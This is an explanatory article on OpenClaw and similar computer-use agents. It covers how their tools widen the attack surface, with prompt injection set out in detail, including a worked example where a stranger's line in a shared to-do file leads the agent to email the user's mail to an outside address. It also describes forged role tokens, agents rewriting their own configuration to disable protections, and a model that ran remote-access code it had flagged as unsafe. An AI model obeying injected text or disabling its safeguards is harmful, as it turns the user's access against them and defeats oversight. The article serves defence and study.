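# Computer-use agents in open-source frameworks such as OpenClaw: how tool access widens the attack surface

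## What a computer-use agent is and how OpenClaw is built

A computer-use agent is a language model that runs in a loop and operates a computer through tools, such as a command shell, file access, a browser, or a mouse and keyboard. It can move a file, run a program or send a message itself, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers with text and leaves the person to act on it. Several open-source projects let people install such an agent on their own machine and connect it to their accounts. The best known is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. Its users mostly talk to it through messaging services they already have, such as WhatsApp or Telegram, while the program keeps running on a laptop, a spare desktop or a rented server.

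A computer-use agent is useful because of what it can access, and an attacker who steers it gains the same access. How serious that is depends on how the software passes text to the model and what it does with the model's output.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and images and produces text. It cannot open a file or send an email on its own. The surrounding software, called the framework, supplies those abilities.

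The framework begins each turn of the loop by assembling the context, which is all the text and images the model receives before it chooses its next step. The context normally contains standing instructions, a description of the available tools, the conversation so far and the new request. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, a tutorial for developers, calls context assembly the most consequential engineering decision in an agentic system because the model has no other access to this information.

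The framework sends the context to the model, and the model returns either a reply or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the file-reading tool and a file path. It has no effect on the computer until the framework extracts it from the model's output and runs it. The framework then adds the result to the context and sends the longer context back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a reply with no tool call, or until a time limit or a person stops the run.

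The announcement of OpenClaw 2.0 gives an everyday example. Your brother asks by iMessage which iPad you bought for your father, and you tell the agent to find the answer and reply. The agent might make four tool calls: read your brother's message, search your mailbox, open the emailed receipt, and send the reply. The model picks each call based on what is in its context at the time, rather than following a sequence written in advance. By the last call, the context contains an email from a shop as well as your request.

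### Screenshots and structured tools

Some agents use a computer by looking at the screen, as a person does. The framework sends the model a screenshot, the model returns an action such as a click at a given position or some typed text, and the framework performs the action and takes a new screenshot. This works with almost any program that has a visible interface, but it takes many small steps and the model can misread the screenshot. OpenAI's "dots", the always-on assistants in ChatGPT, are a closed-source product with abilities of this sort. According to ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026), a developer can have a dot click through an application's interface on another computer and report where it breaks.

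Other agents use structured tools, which take text arguments and return text results without going through the screen. For example, the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, described asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to play a song on his Mac. Claude Code proposed a single scripted command that searched the library and played the first match. An agent working from screenshots would have had to find the Music application, then its search box, then the right row in the results.

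OpenClaw mainly uses structured tools. On 1 February 2026, Willison's installation listed tools to read, write and edit files, run shell commands and manage the resulting processes, search the web and fetch pages, and control a browser. The browser tool can also take screenshots, but most of the work goes through text. Someone supervising the agent may therefore see nothing on the screen while a single shell command changes thousands of files.

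### One message through OpenClaw

Suppose the user sends the request about the iPad through Telegram, one of the messaging services, called channels, through which people reach OpenClaw's agent. The message arrives at the gateway, a process that runs continuously, keeps the connections to every channel open, holds the configuration and credentials, and passes on tool calls. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* prescribes one gateway per host, meaning the machine and operating-system account under which the gateway runs. The Mac application, the command line and the web interface are all clients of the gateway. As of November 2026, the gateway listens by default only on the machine's loopback address, which other computers cannot reach directly.

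The gateway first decides whether to admit the message. By default, according to OpenClaw's *Security* documentation as of October 2026, most channels reply to a direct message from an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message. In group chats, the gateway accepts only groups on an allowlist, and usually only messages that mention the agent. However, some workplace channels treat every workspace member as trusted, and the ready-made container images listen on an exposed address and need a login in front of them.

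An admitted message joins a session, which is one continuing conversation with its own history. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* documentation of May 2026 describes the run that follows. OpenClaw handles one run at a time in each session, so that messages sent in quick succession do not trigger conflicting tool calls. It then prepares the workspace, the folder where the agent keeps its working files, standing instructions and memory, and loads the skills. A skill is an installable folder of instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular task. OpenClaw builds the system prompt, the standing text at the start of the context, from its own base prompt, the skills, the context files and any settings for that run.

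The context can also include text from people who are not authorized to command the agent. A message may quote someone else or belong to a thread that contains earlier messages from strangers. In its May 2026 security guidance, OpenClaw distinguished between who may trigger a run and what extra text the model receives. By default at that date, it kept quoted and historical text as received, regardless of who wrote it. With those settings, an allowlist controls who can start the agent but not whose text reaches the model.

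OpenClaw has no language model of its own, so it sends the context to one the user chooses. The options include models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, as well as models that run locally. With a remote model, the context leaves the machine on every turn, including any private mail the agent has just opened. Models can take only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw summarises the older part of a long conversation and uses the summary in later turns. It calls this step compaction.

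When the model returns a tool call, OpenClaw plugins (add-on programs) can block it or change its arguments before it runs. Shell commands then go to one of three places, which OpenClaw set out in September 2026: the gateway's own host, a sandbox (a restricted environment with limited access to files, processes and network), or a node. A node is a second device paired with the gateway, such as a phone, a Mac or a machine without a screen. Nodes can give the gateway access to their camera, location or screen recordings, and a paired Mac can also run shell commands. In the May guidance, OpenClaw's developers call this last ability remote code execution on the Mac. Pairing identifies the device, but whether someone must confirm each later command depends on the gateway's command policy and the node's approval settings.

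OpenClaw trims the result if it is too large, then sends the model the longer context. Under the May 2026 default, a run could continue this way for up to 48 hours. Once the model produces its answer, the gateway drops any confirmation that would repeat a message the agent has already sent with a tool, and delivers the rest to Telegram. The gateway also keeps transcripts, which in May 2026 were files on the host's disk that any process or user with access to that part of the file system could read.

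The gateway has a scheduler, so an agent can start a run at a set time without a message from a person, check an inbox and report what it found. Willison considers this one of the main attractions of such software, along with controlling a computer from a phone. It also means the agent may read new material while its user is asleep.

*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of threats and defences, divides the same system into seven components: user interface, gateway, agent runtime, reasoning engine, skills, memory and execution nodes. These terms closely match the project's own, but "node" has a different meaning. Wang and colleagues count the local file system, terminal and browser as "execution nodes", whereas OpenClaw's developers use "node" only for a paired device.

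### History and comparable frameworks

OpenClaw began on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a command-line relay for WhatsApp. Willison traced its later names through the project's version history: CLAWDIS on 3 December, Clawdbot in early January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. The change to Moltbot followed trademark complaints from Anthropic, whose Claude models had inspired the earlier name. By 15 February the project had 196,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to follow, and Wang and colleagues put the figure above 330,000 in May. Steinberger joined OpenAI in mid-February. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberger*, quoted the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as promising that OpenClaw would live on as an open-source project in a foundation with OpenAI's support. In March, authorities in Beijing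 moved to limit the software's use in government bodies, banks and state-owned companies on security grounds, while several local governments in China announced measures to foster an industry based on it. The OpenClaw Foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) identifies it as version 2026.8.1 and counts 933 contributors and more than 16,000 proposed code changes. The project estimates that this release contained about half of all the changes it had ever merged. The developers had published 106 releases in 230 days before version 2.0, and OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) has since followed, so a description of the software's defaults can go out of date within weeks.

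OpenClaw now has enough imitators and rivals that "claw" has become a loose name for the category. Willison uses it for agents that generally run on personal hardware, communicate through messaging services, and both follow direct instructions and schedule tasks. Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher who popularised the term, reported after a quick skim of one such agent, NanoClaw, in February 2026 that its core was about 4,000 lines of code and that it ran everything in containers by default. One person can read through a program of that size, which is hardly true of OpenClaw. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, is closer to OpenClaw in design, with its own gateway and loop. According to Nous Research's *Agent loop* documentation, Hermes also sets a budget of loop iterations that the main agent shares with any subagents it starts. Willison's *Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) notes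 that the payments company Block donated Goose, its extensible agent, to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025.

### Attack surface, trust boundaries and the one-operator assumption

A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can influence the system or take something out of it. For a plain chatbot, this is roughly the conversation and the provider's servers. For the agent in the iPad example, it includes the message thread with the brother, the mailbox, every installed skill, the gateway's network port, any paired device, and every channel through which the agent can send something. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger surface mainly to the agent's ability to both perform highly privileged operations and remember things from one task to the next.

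A trust boundary is a point where a system must check data or requests because the two sides do not deserve equal trust. The pairing code for unknown senders protects one such boundary, and the gateway's login protects another. A less obvious boundary separates the model from the gateway's configuration. In version 2026.4.23, OpenClaw's developers restricted the settings that an agent may change for itself to a short list. Their reasoning appears in a security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), which describes the model as "not a trusted principal", meaning that its requests carry no authority of their own, even when it is working for the owner.

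OpenClaw sets far fewer boundaries between people. The May 2026 guidance assumed one trusted operator per gateway and disclaimed any protection between hostile users who share one. As of September 2026, OpenClaw's *Security trust model* is slightly broader, allowing "a single operator or a mutually trusting team", but people who do not trust each other still need separate gateways, and ideally separate operating-system accounts or machines.

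Everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use tools. If the agent can read the company's files, so, in effect, can any colleague who can message it. Sessions do little to limit this access, because a session identifier only routes messages to the right conversation and does not grant or deny permissions. Under the September defaults, an agent running outside a sandbox could read and search every other agent's sessions on the same gateway, including other users' transcripts. Version 2.0 added shared sessions for teams, and an operator can give named colleagues different roles, but the developers describe those roles as guardrails for collaboration, not as isolation.

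This design is reasonable for a personal assistant, and the project states it openly. But it restricts who may give orders, not what the agent reads. In the iPad example, the user is the only operator, yet the agent also reads text from a brother and a shop, and anyone who knows the user's email address can add to the mailbox. OpenClaw's developers accept this, and tell operators to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage that manipulation can do. They close a report as expected behaviour if it shows only that planted text misled the model, without getting past a login, a tool rule or a sandbox.

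However, OpenClaw's defaults do little to limit what the agent can do. The settings the project calls conservative mostly control who can reach the gateway. Once a message gets through, the September 2026 defaults let the model run shell commands on the host without human approval, and sandboxing is off until the operator turns it on.

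## What the agent can reach through its tools

As of October 2026, OpenClaw's *Overview* of its tools sorts them into 14 categories, including shell commands, files, web search, a browser, messaging, scheduling, paired devices and plugins. An agent may not have all of them, because the gateway removes every tool that the operator's settings forbid before each call to the model, and the model receives no description of the removed tools. In May 2026, a new local installation of OpenClaw started with a tool profile named "coding". It included files, the shell, web search, sessions, memory and scheduling, but not the browser, the messaging tool, paired devices or the tool that manages the gateway. This profile is less restrictive than it looks, because the agent can use the shell to do much of what the missing tools do.

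### The shell and the user's own authority

A shell command can start any program on the machine. Through the shell, the agent can read, change or delete files, install software, and open network connections that can carry data out. OpenClaw's *Exec tool* documentation of October 2026 warns that removing the separate file-writing tools does not make the shell read-only. A command can also outlast the conversation that started it. Commands time out after 30 minutes by default, but the model can turn off the limit for a single call and leave a program running in the background.

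The operating system limits what a command can access based on the account it runs under, regardless of who proposed the command. The gateway normally runs under the user's own account, and every command it starts inherits that account's rights, so the agent can open any file the user can open without typing a password.

By default, nobody has to confirm the command either, and this was still true in October 2026. In the documentation for version 2026.5.7, OpenClaw's developers call this setting "YOLO mode" and describe the missing prompt as intentional, not as a vulnerability.

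Stored keys extend this authority beyond the machine. Programmers in particular tend to keep keys for logging in to remote servers, passwords for cloud services, and tokens for publishing software in hidden folders in their home directory. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* guidance of October 2026 lists several of these folders that an operator cannot share with a sandbox, but a command that runs directly on the host can still read them. An attacker who obtains a copy of such a key can use it from another computer, even after the agent is shut down, until the owner cancels the key.

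OpenClaw has some protection for credentials that the operator stores with it. One tool lets the agent obtain a credential without seeing it. An optional proxy, off by default in October, gives shell commands a placeholder and substitutes the real secret only when a request leaves the machine. Neither protects a key stored as an ordinary file in the home directory.

The user's account normally cannot read other people's private files on the same machine, and it needs an administrator's password to change the system itself.

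### Files

The file tools read, write, edit and patch files. They send nothing out on their own, except what reaches a remote model through the context.

The agent starts in a folder called the workspace, but its file tools can also reach files outside it, which users may not expect. *docs: clarify workspace vs sandbox*, a change to the project's documentation from when it was called Clawdbot, warned that a full file path could still lead anywhere on the host. A setting that confines the file tools to the workspace existed by version 2026.2.23, when a security advisory from OSV described it as optional and off by default. It was still optional in October. OpenClaw does confine the patching tool to the workspace unless the operator decides otherwise. Confining the other file tools achieves little while the agent also has an unsandboxed shell, because a shell command can open the same files.

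Writing a file can also cause a command to run later. Many programs read a settings file or script when they start, and a line added there takes effect the next time the user logs in or opens a terminal. Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, list modified startup scripts among the ways an attacker could keep access to a machine after the original weakness is gone. They also point out that useful access is hard to separate from dangerous access, because an agent that can install a project's dependencies must be able to download and run other people's scripts.

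### The browser

A website recognises a returning user by data that the browser saved at the last login. An agent that controls the browser can therefore use any account that is still logged in, without knowing the password. It can read a bank statement or an order history, change settings, place orders, and send data out through any form or upload button.

The damage an agent can do through a browser depends on which accounts the browser is logged in to. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* guidance of September 2026 recommends giving the agent a separate browser profile, which is the default, and turning off password managers and synchronisation where possible. A new profile has no logins, so the agent gains access to each account when the user signs in to it. The user can also connect the agent to their everyday Chrome browser through an extension, which exposes either a chosen group of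 tabs or every ordinary tab in that Chrome profile. OpenClaw recommended exposing every ordinary tab for new connections to a personal browser.

A browser on a home or office network can also reach pages that outsiders cannot, such as the router's settings or an internal company site. OpenClaw blocks these private addresses by default, but according to the guidance, redirects, the first request from a pop-up window and some background traffic can get past the block. The developers say that complete prevention requires a control on the network itself. The block also applies only to the browser, so it does not cover connections made by shell commands.

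### Mail and chat

The messaging tool can send, edit and delete messages and start new threads. As of October 2026, it can do so across conversations and services by default, so a request that arrives through OpenClaw's web chat can lead to a post on Discord. Existing installations adopted this default when they upgraded, unless the operator had turned it off.

An attacker who belongs to any conversation the agent can post in can receive data there. The attacker can also exploit the fact that a message from the user's account, or from an assistant that colleagues already know, is more believable than one from a stranger. Operators can use two settings to restrict sending to the current conversation. These settings do not limit what the agent reads, and they do not cover every message sent through OpenClaw's command-line program, which an agent with a shell may be able to run.

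OpenClaw's overview lists no mail tool, so an agent would reach a mailbox through a plugin, a command-line mail program or webmail in the browser. A mailbox is especially sensitive because strangers can send text to it, it often holds years of private correspondence, and the agent can use it to write to anyone. It also receives password-reset links for many of the user's other accounts, so an agent that can read new mail could help an attacker take over those accounts.

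### Paired devices and scheduled tasks

Pairing a second device gives the agent access to that device's data and abilities, such as a phone's camera and location. By default, the agent can run shell commands on a paired Mac without an approval prompt, as it can on the gateway's own host, though settings on the Mac can be stricter. If the gateway runs on a rented server and the user pairs a laptop so the agent can use its browser, anyone who controls the agent on the server can also act through the accounts logged in on the laptop.

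Each scheduled job starts a run with whatever tools the agent has at that time, though the scheduler itself neither reads private data nor sends it anywhere. An instruction that reaches the agent on Monday afternoon could therefore take effect on Wednesday night, when nobody is watching. OpenClaw's developers advise operators to deny the scheduling tool to any agent that handles untrusted content, along with the gateway tool and two tools for starting and messaging other agents. Nearly every agent that reads the web or a mailbox handles such content. Denying the scheduling tool still leaves the operating system's own scheduler in place. A shell command can normally set up jobs there, and Shan and colleagues name it as another way for an attacker to keep access.

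### Tools that change the agent itself

Some tools can change OpenClaw's own settings, and in April 2026 these could weaken the controls around the agent. According to GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026), a check on the gateway tool failed to cover several settings meant only for the operator, including those for sandboxing, plugins and login. A model with access to the tool could have followed injected instructions to change these settings permanently. GitLab rates the severity as medium because an outsider would first have to get the model to make the changes.

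By October the gateway tool could no longer write to the configuration. It can still read the configuration, which may reveal secrets and the layout of the user's machines, so OpenClaw reserves the tool for the owner's requests. Agents now request lasting changes through a separate helper, which accepts only defined operations and applies the permissions of the run that made the request. In a restricted run, a person has to approve the changes. With the default permissions, called Full Access, the helper makes permitted changes without approval.

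Another tool installs and enables plugins, which run inside the gateway process. The gateway holds credentials and channel connections, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, so a plugin's code gains access to both. The developers therefore tell operators to treat plugins as trusted code.

These restrictions all apply to particular tools, but the configuration is also a file on the host's disk. OpenClaw's developers tell operators to treat anyone who can modify the folder containing that file as a trusted operator. The project explicitly denies the model an operator's authority, but a model with an unsandboxed shell can usually modify the folder. On a default installation, then, the restriction on the gateway tool stops the model from changing the settings through that tool, but usually not from editing the file directly.

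### What penetration testers found

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026), a paper by IBM security researchers, examines OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026. It reports that OpenClaw typically runs with the same privileges as the host user, that the agent can reach its own source code and program files, and that the main session runs outside a sandbox by default. In theory, an attacker could inject instructions that make the agent rewrite its configuration or code and turn off its protections. Some users let their account run administrator commands without a password, in which case a compromised session could also change users' passwords and keep control of the whole computer.

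Eykholt and colleagues consider this an inherent result of letting an agent act as the user, which no single patch will remove. However, they analysed OpenClaw's design and do not report carrying out the self-modification. They credit the project with many layers of defence, mostly lists of permitted people and tools, but worry that these are hard to configure correctly. Rules can apply to the whole installation, one agent, one session or one tool, and the order of precedence is complicated. An automatic audit can miss a rule that is valid but does not do what the user meant.

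The hands-on evidence in their paper comes from two proprietary products that they attacked in 2025. One was an assistant that helped developers fix bugs reported on GitHub. Anyone who could file a bug report could hide instructions in text that the web page did not display but the model received. The assistant could follow those instructions when the code's owner asked it to look at the report. Its developers had allowed only an approved list of shell commands, but some of those commands could start other programs, and the testers gained control of the container where the assistant ran. From there they could reach cloud storage with copies of other code repositories that used the service. The existing monitoring flagged none of this because the activity came from a trusted internal system.

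The other product let users build chatbots with a tool for running Python code. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the machine, the model identified it as potentially unsafe, then wrote it and ran it anyway. The container that ran the code had no limits on outgoing connections. It held certificates and the addresses of internal services, and it kept data from earlier runs, so one user might have found another's files.

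In both products, much of the potential harm came from what the developers had left within the tool's reach, such as the storage, the network and the leftover data. The attackers got into the assistant through the bug report, and the container's access to storage exposed other people's code. These findings cover only two products tested by one team, so they don't show how common such weaknesses are.

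### Why tools add up to more than their sum

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) describes four properties of such agents as "individually manageable but jointly destabilizing": they read untrusted content, continue a task without asking, accept extensions, and have access to files, credentials and the operating system. It is a design paper and reports no experiments.

Suppose hostile text can reach an agent through five entry points: chat messages, email, web pages, shared documents and installed skills. The agent can read four stores of private data (the user's files, stored keys, mailbox and chat history) and send data out in three ways (the messaging tool, email and network connections from the shell). An attacker needs one of each to steal data. Because the same agent handles them all, text from any entry point could lead it to read any store and send the data through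 any outlet, which makes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible routes.

| Change to the agent | Entry points × stores × outlets | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 4 × 3 | 60 |
| Remove one entry point | 4 × 4 × 3 | 48 |
| Remove one store | 5 × 3 × 3 | 45 |
| Remove one outlet | 5 × 4 × 2 | 40 |
| Add a logged-in browser | 6 × 5 × 4 | 120 |

Removing one outlet eliminates 20 routes, more than removing an entry point or a store, because there are fewer outlets than entry points or stores. Removing all three outlets would bring the count to zero. The browser doubles the total because it adds an entry point (other people's posts and messages inside the accounts), a store (the private contents of those accounts), and an outlet (forms through which to send data).

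Splitting the work between two agents can sharply reduce the number of routes. Suppose one agent handles web pages, shared documents and skills, with one store and one outlet, and the other handles chat and email, with the remaining three stores and two outlets. That leaves (3 × 1 × 1) + (2 × 3 × 2) = 15 routes, but only if the agents are separate. By default, unsandboxed agents on one OpenClaw gateway can read each other's sessions and send each other messages, so text that misleads one agent can reach the other. To benefit from the split, the operator also has to close those connections.

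Web pages can also be a way out, although the list above counts them only as a way in. To fetch a page, the agent has to send a request to someone else's server, and the address it requests can contain private data. Counting this as a fourth outlet gives 80 routes instead of 60. The count can also mislead when an operator removes a tool. Removing the messaging tool but leaving the shell lowers the count, but the agent may still be able to send the same message with a shell command.

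More importantly, the count treats every route as equally likely and equally harmful. If nine out of ten hostile texts arrived by email, blocking email as an entry point would remove only 12 of the 60 routes but 90 percent of the attempts. A route to a cloud administrator's key matters far more than a route to a shopping list. A better estimate would multiply the probability of each route by the harm it could do and add up the results, but nobody has reliable probabilities for a particular user's installation. The count also omits harm that needs no outlet, such as deleted files or an unwanted purchase, and attacks that take place over several sessions. The count is most useful for showing how quickly routes multiply when one agent has access to everything.

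### Ways in and extent of damage

These examples involve both the width of the attack surface, which is the number of ways an attacker can influence the agent, and the damage an attacker can do after succeeding, which security engineers often call the blast radius. An agent that reads thousands of public web pages but has no private data, shell or accounts has a wide attack surface and a small blast radius. If an agent takes messages only from its owner but has credentials for a company's servers, attackers have few ways to influence it, but a single successful attack could be disastrous.

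Tools differ in how much they add to the ways an attacker can reach the agent and to the damage an attacker can do. Web search mostly adds ways in. The shell adds some, since command output can contain hostile text, but it mainly increases the possible damage. A mailbox greatly increases both.

OpenClaw's pairing codes keep strangers from giving the agent instructions, but they don't limit what it can do after a hostile email has misled it. The developers' May 2026 advice for agents shared within a company does limit this. They recommended a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container, with its own operating-system user, browser profile and accounts, and no login to anyone's personal Apple or Google account or password manager. An agent set up this way is as easy to mislead as before, but it has no access to personal mail or private keys.

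A personal assistant's entry points for attack are hard to reduce because much of its job is reading what other people send. The user has more control over how much damage an attack can do, by choosing which accounts to log in to, which keys to keep on the machine and whether to give the agent a shell. But restricting access also makes the assistant less useful. Without access to the mailbox, it could not have found the receipt for the iPad.

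## Prompt injection: how text the agent reads becomes an instruction

The agent needs the shop's email to find out which iPad the user bought. Another email in the same mailbox could contain instructions for the agent, such as forwarding the user's private messages. If the model follows them, the sender has used the user's tools without logging in to anything. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An attacker puts instructions into the text a model receives, and the model carries them out even though the attacker has no authority to give it orders.

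Prompt injection is direct when the attacker writes to the agent, for instance in a chat message, and indirect when the attacker places instructions in content that the agent reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), a draft list of threats to the software, uses the same two categories. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) adds a third, in which the attacker manipulates the output of a tool. Since OpenClaw's agent receives most outside content as tool output, it is simpler to count this type as indirect.

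Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a command to the site's database. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) gave an early description of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They demonstrated it on applications they built for the purpose and on real systems such as Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and argued that it let attackers affect users remotely.

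For a personal assistant, indirect prompt injection matters most because it can work even if only the owner can message the agent, as OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* guidance of September 2026 notes.

### Jailbreaks, software exploits and mistakes

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to break its own safety rules. Willison (2024), who complained about this confusion, defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model (definitions reproduced in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). But according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two widely used catalogues of AI threats, from OWASP and MITRE, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

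Jailbreaks and indirect injections have different victims and call for different defences. A jailbreaker usually wants something the model should refuse to give anyone, such as instructions for making a weapon. The victim of an indirect injection is usually the user, and the action itself may be ordinary. A model's safety rules don't forbid summarising a mailbox and emailing the summary to someone, because users often ask for that, but the same action is an attack when the instruction comes from an attacker rather than the user.

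A software exploit makes code do something its developers did not intend, such as skip a password check. Prompt injection can succeed even when every program works as designed. The file tool opens the right file, and the mail program sends the message to the address it received, so there may be no faulty code to fix. The two can also combine, as in the April 2026 flaw in OpenClaw's gateway tool.

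A model can also cause harm with no attacker involved, for example by sending a receipt to the wrong person. To exclude such mistakes, *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), a set of injection tests run on a live OpenClaw installation, counts an attack as successful only if the attacker's text influenced what the agent did and the attacker's goal was achieved. The first condition rules out cases where the agent deletes the wrong file by itself, and the second rules out cases where it starts to follow an injected instruction but gives up.

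### Instructions and data in one stream

A model receives its context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software shows where each part came from by inserting labels called roles, which are also tokens in that sequence. The system role usually marks standing instructions, the user role marks requests, the assistant role marks the model's earlier replies, and the tool role marks results such as the text of a web page.

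Developers then train the model to rank the roles. It should follow the system text first, follow the user's requests within those limits, and use tool results as information without obeying any instructions in them. Nothing outside the model enforces this ranking. The model learns it from examples and can get it wrong.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the user's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database engine cannot interpret the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far.

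This explains why injection is possible, but not why a model that has learned the ranking still breaks it. The model might identify a sentence as web page text and follow it anyway, or it might fail to identify the source. Studies that looked only at models' answers could not distinguish these two causes.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models' internal activity depended more on how text sounded than on its role label. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which label a passage carried. Since the passages were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four models, the classifier still gave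 these messages an average probability of 76 to 88 percent of being user text, and never more than 20 percent of being tool text.

The researchers also tested whether this confusion makes attacks more likely to succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, the attack worked 2 percent of the time when the injected request registered least strongly as user text, and 70 percent of the time when it registered most strongly. They could measure how strongly it registered before the model produced any output. This is good evidence that misreading the source of text contributes to successful attacks. However, all four models in the labelling experiment were of moderate size (20 to 120 billion parameters), and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

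Newer models resist injection better, according to OpenClaw's developers, but Ye and colleagues argue that current defences rely on memorising attacks. A model may refuse to upload a file of passwords because its training included many attacks that ask for one, without identifying that the request came from a web page. This resistance is weaker against unfamiliar attacks. A model that treats every upload as suspicious will also sometimes refuse one that its owner wants.

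The length of a system prompt may also cause problems. Ye and colleagues found that text in a system prompt registered less as system text the further it was from the beginning, and that adding more system labels did not help. A safety rule near the end of a long prompt might therefore influence the model less than its author expects, though the researchers did not test OpenClaw's prompt.

### How OpenClaw marks outside content

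OpenClaw adds its own labels to those the model already receives. As of September 2026, it puts boundary markers around external content, including text extracted from attached documents, and notes that the source is external. In some cases it adds a longer security notice. According to Mint Security's *When AI Agents Browse Unprotected*, an audit of version 2026.2.9, this notice tells the model not to treat the content as system instructions and to ignore any requests in it to delete data, run system commands, reveal sensitive information or message third parties.

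OpenClaw did not apply the marking everywhere. According to the audit, in that version a page that the agent opened with the web-fetching tool came with the markers and the notice, but the same page had neither if the agent downloaded it with a shell command. A skill's author could therefore determine, perhaps unknowingly, whether the model received a warning. OpenClaw also scanned some incoming content for phrases typical of injection, but it only logged the matches and passed the text on.

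Attackers may also try to forge the labels. Some servers for running models at home convert certain character sequences in ordinary text into real role labels, so part of a web page could look to the model like a message from the user or the system. MITRE (2026), which catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes a demonstration in which a web page used imitation control tokens to get OpenClaw's model to run a command. By September, OpenClaw was removing the known sequences for several families of models before the text reached the model. Code does the removal, so this protection doesn't depend on how the model behaves. But OpenClaw's developers describe it as closing "one specific tokenizer-layer bypass", and an attacker can still write an instruction in plain English.

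The markers and the notice are only advice to the model, because they are text in the same stream as the attacker's. The gateway doesn't check whether the model followed them. A tool call prompted by text on a web page looks the same as one the user requested, and the gateway runs it if the tool's settings allow it. The February threat model rates the remaining risk of indirect injection as high because the "LLM may ignore wrapper instructions". *Agents*, a change to OpenClaw's documentation on the system prompt, likewise calls the prompt's safety rules "advisory" and refers operators to tool policy, approvals, sandboxing and channel allowlists for enforcement.

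Marking data as separate from instructions is still worthwhile, and David C cites Microsoft research in which it made injection harder. He is more sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that has more access than the attacker and that the attacker may always be able to mislead. Designers should therefore plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

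### A stranger's item in a shared to-do file

Suppose the user keeps a to-do file in a folder shared with several colleagues, and a stranger has gained access to the folder. The file lists ordinary tasks: check the links in a document, draft a status update and archive old notes. The stranger adds another task at the bottom, worded like routine office work, to send a summary of the user's recent email to an outside address. The user hasn't seen the change and asks the agent to complete the tasks in order and report back briefly.

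Zhao and colleagues tested an arrangement much like this one on OpenClaw version 2026.3.24. Their agent could read and send email through a skill that it ran from the shell. The table below shows how a successful attack might go. Each row gives the text that the framework adds to the context and what the model then returns.

| New text in the context | Who wrote it | Role | What the model returns |
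|---|---|---|---|
| Request to complete the items | The user | User | A call to read the file |
| The to-do file | Colleagues and the stranger | Tool result | Calls that complete the ordinary items |
| Results of those calls | Programs and the document's authors | Tool result | A shell command that fetches recent email |
| The user's recent email | The user's correspondents | Tool result | A shell command that sends a summary to the stranger |
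| Confirmation that the message went out | The mail program | Tool result | A brief completion note for the user |

The stranger's text enters the context in the second row but has no visible effect until the third, when the model has finished the colleagues' items and turns to the last one. Fetching the email looks harmless because users often ask for that. The private data leaves in the fourth row. In its final note, the agent may well tell the user, correctly, that every item is complete.

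The stranger had access to one shared file but not the mailbox. The agent had access to both, and it carried out the stranger's instruction with the user's authority. The attack worked without any component malfunctioning or anyone breaking into the gateway.

The role labels don't determine what the model should have done. The whole file arrives as a tool result under a single label, with nothing to show who wrote each line. Refusing to act on anything in a tool result would block the stranger's item, but it would also block the status update, even though the user has just asked the model to do what the file says.

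Role confusion explains only part of this case, because even a model that knew exactly which text came from the file would still have to judge whether the user's request covered the last item. The user presumably meant the items that colleagues had added for ordinary work. A careful human assistant would probably stop and ask before sending private email to an unknown address. Models sometimes do something similar. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the success rate of attacks through the file ranged from zero to half, depending on the model.

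OpenClaw's security notice would give the model mixed guidance even if the framework attached it to the file. The notice prohibits carrying out commands in the content unless they are appropriate to the user's actual request, but this user asked the agent to carry out what the file contains. The notice also prohibits following instructions to message third parties, which should rule out the last item. In version 2026.2.9, the model may not have received the notice at all, because Mint Security's list of the places where OpenClaw applied the marking did not include the file-reading tool.

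The framework could prevent this by requiring the user's approval for mail to a new address. The agent would then have to pause before sending the summary, however the model had interpreted the file, and the user could refuse if they did not recognise the address.

### Borderline cases

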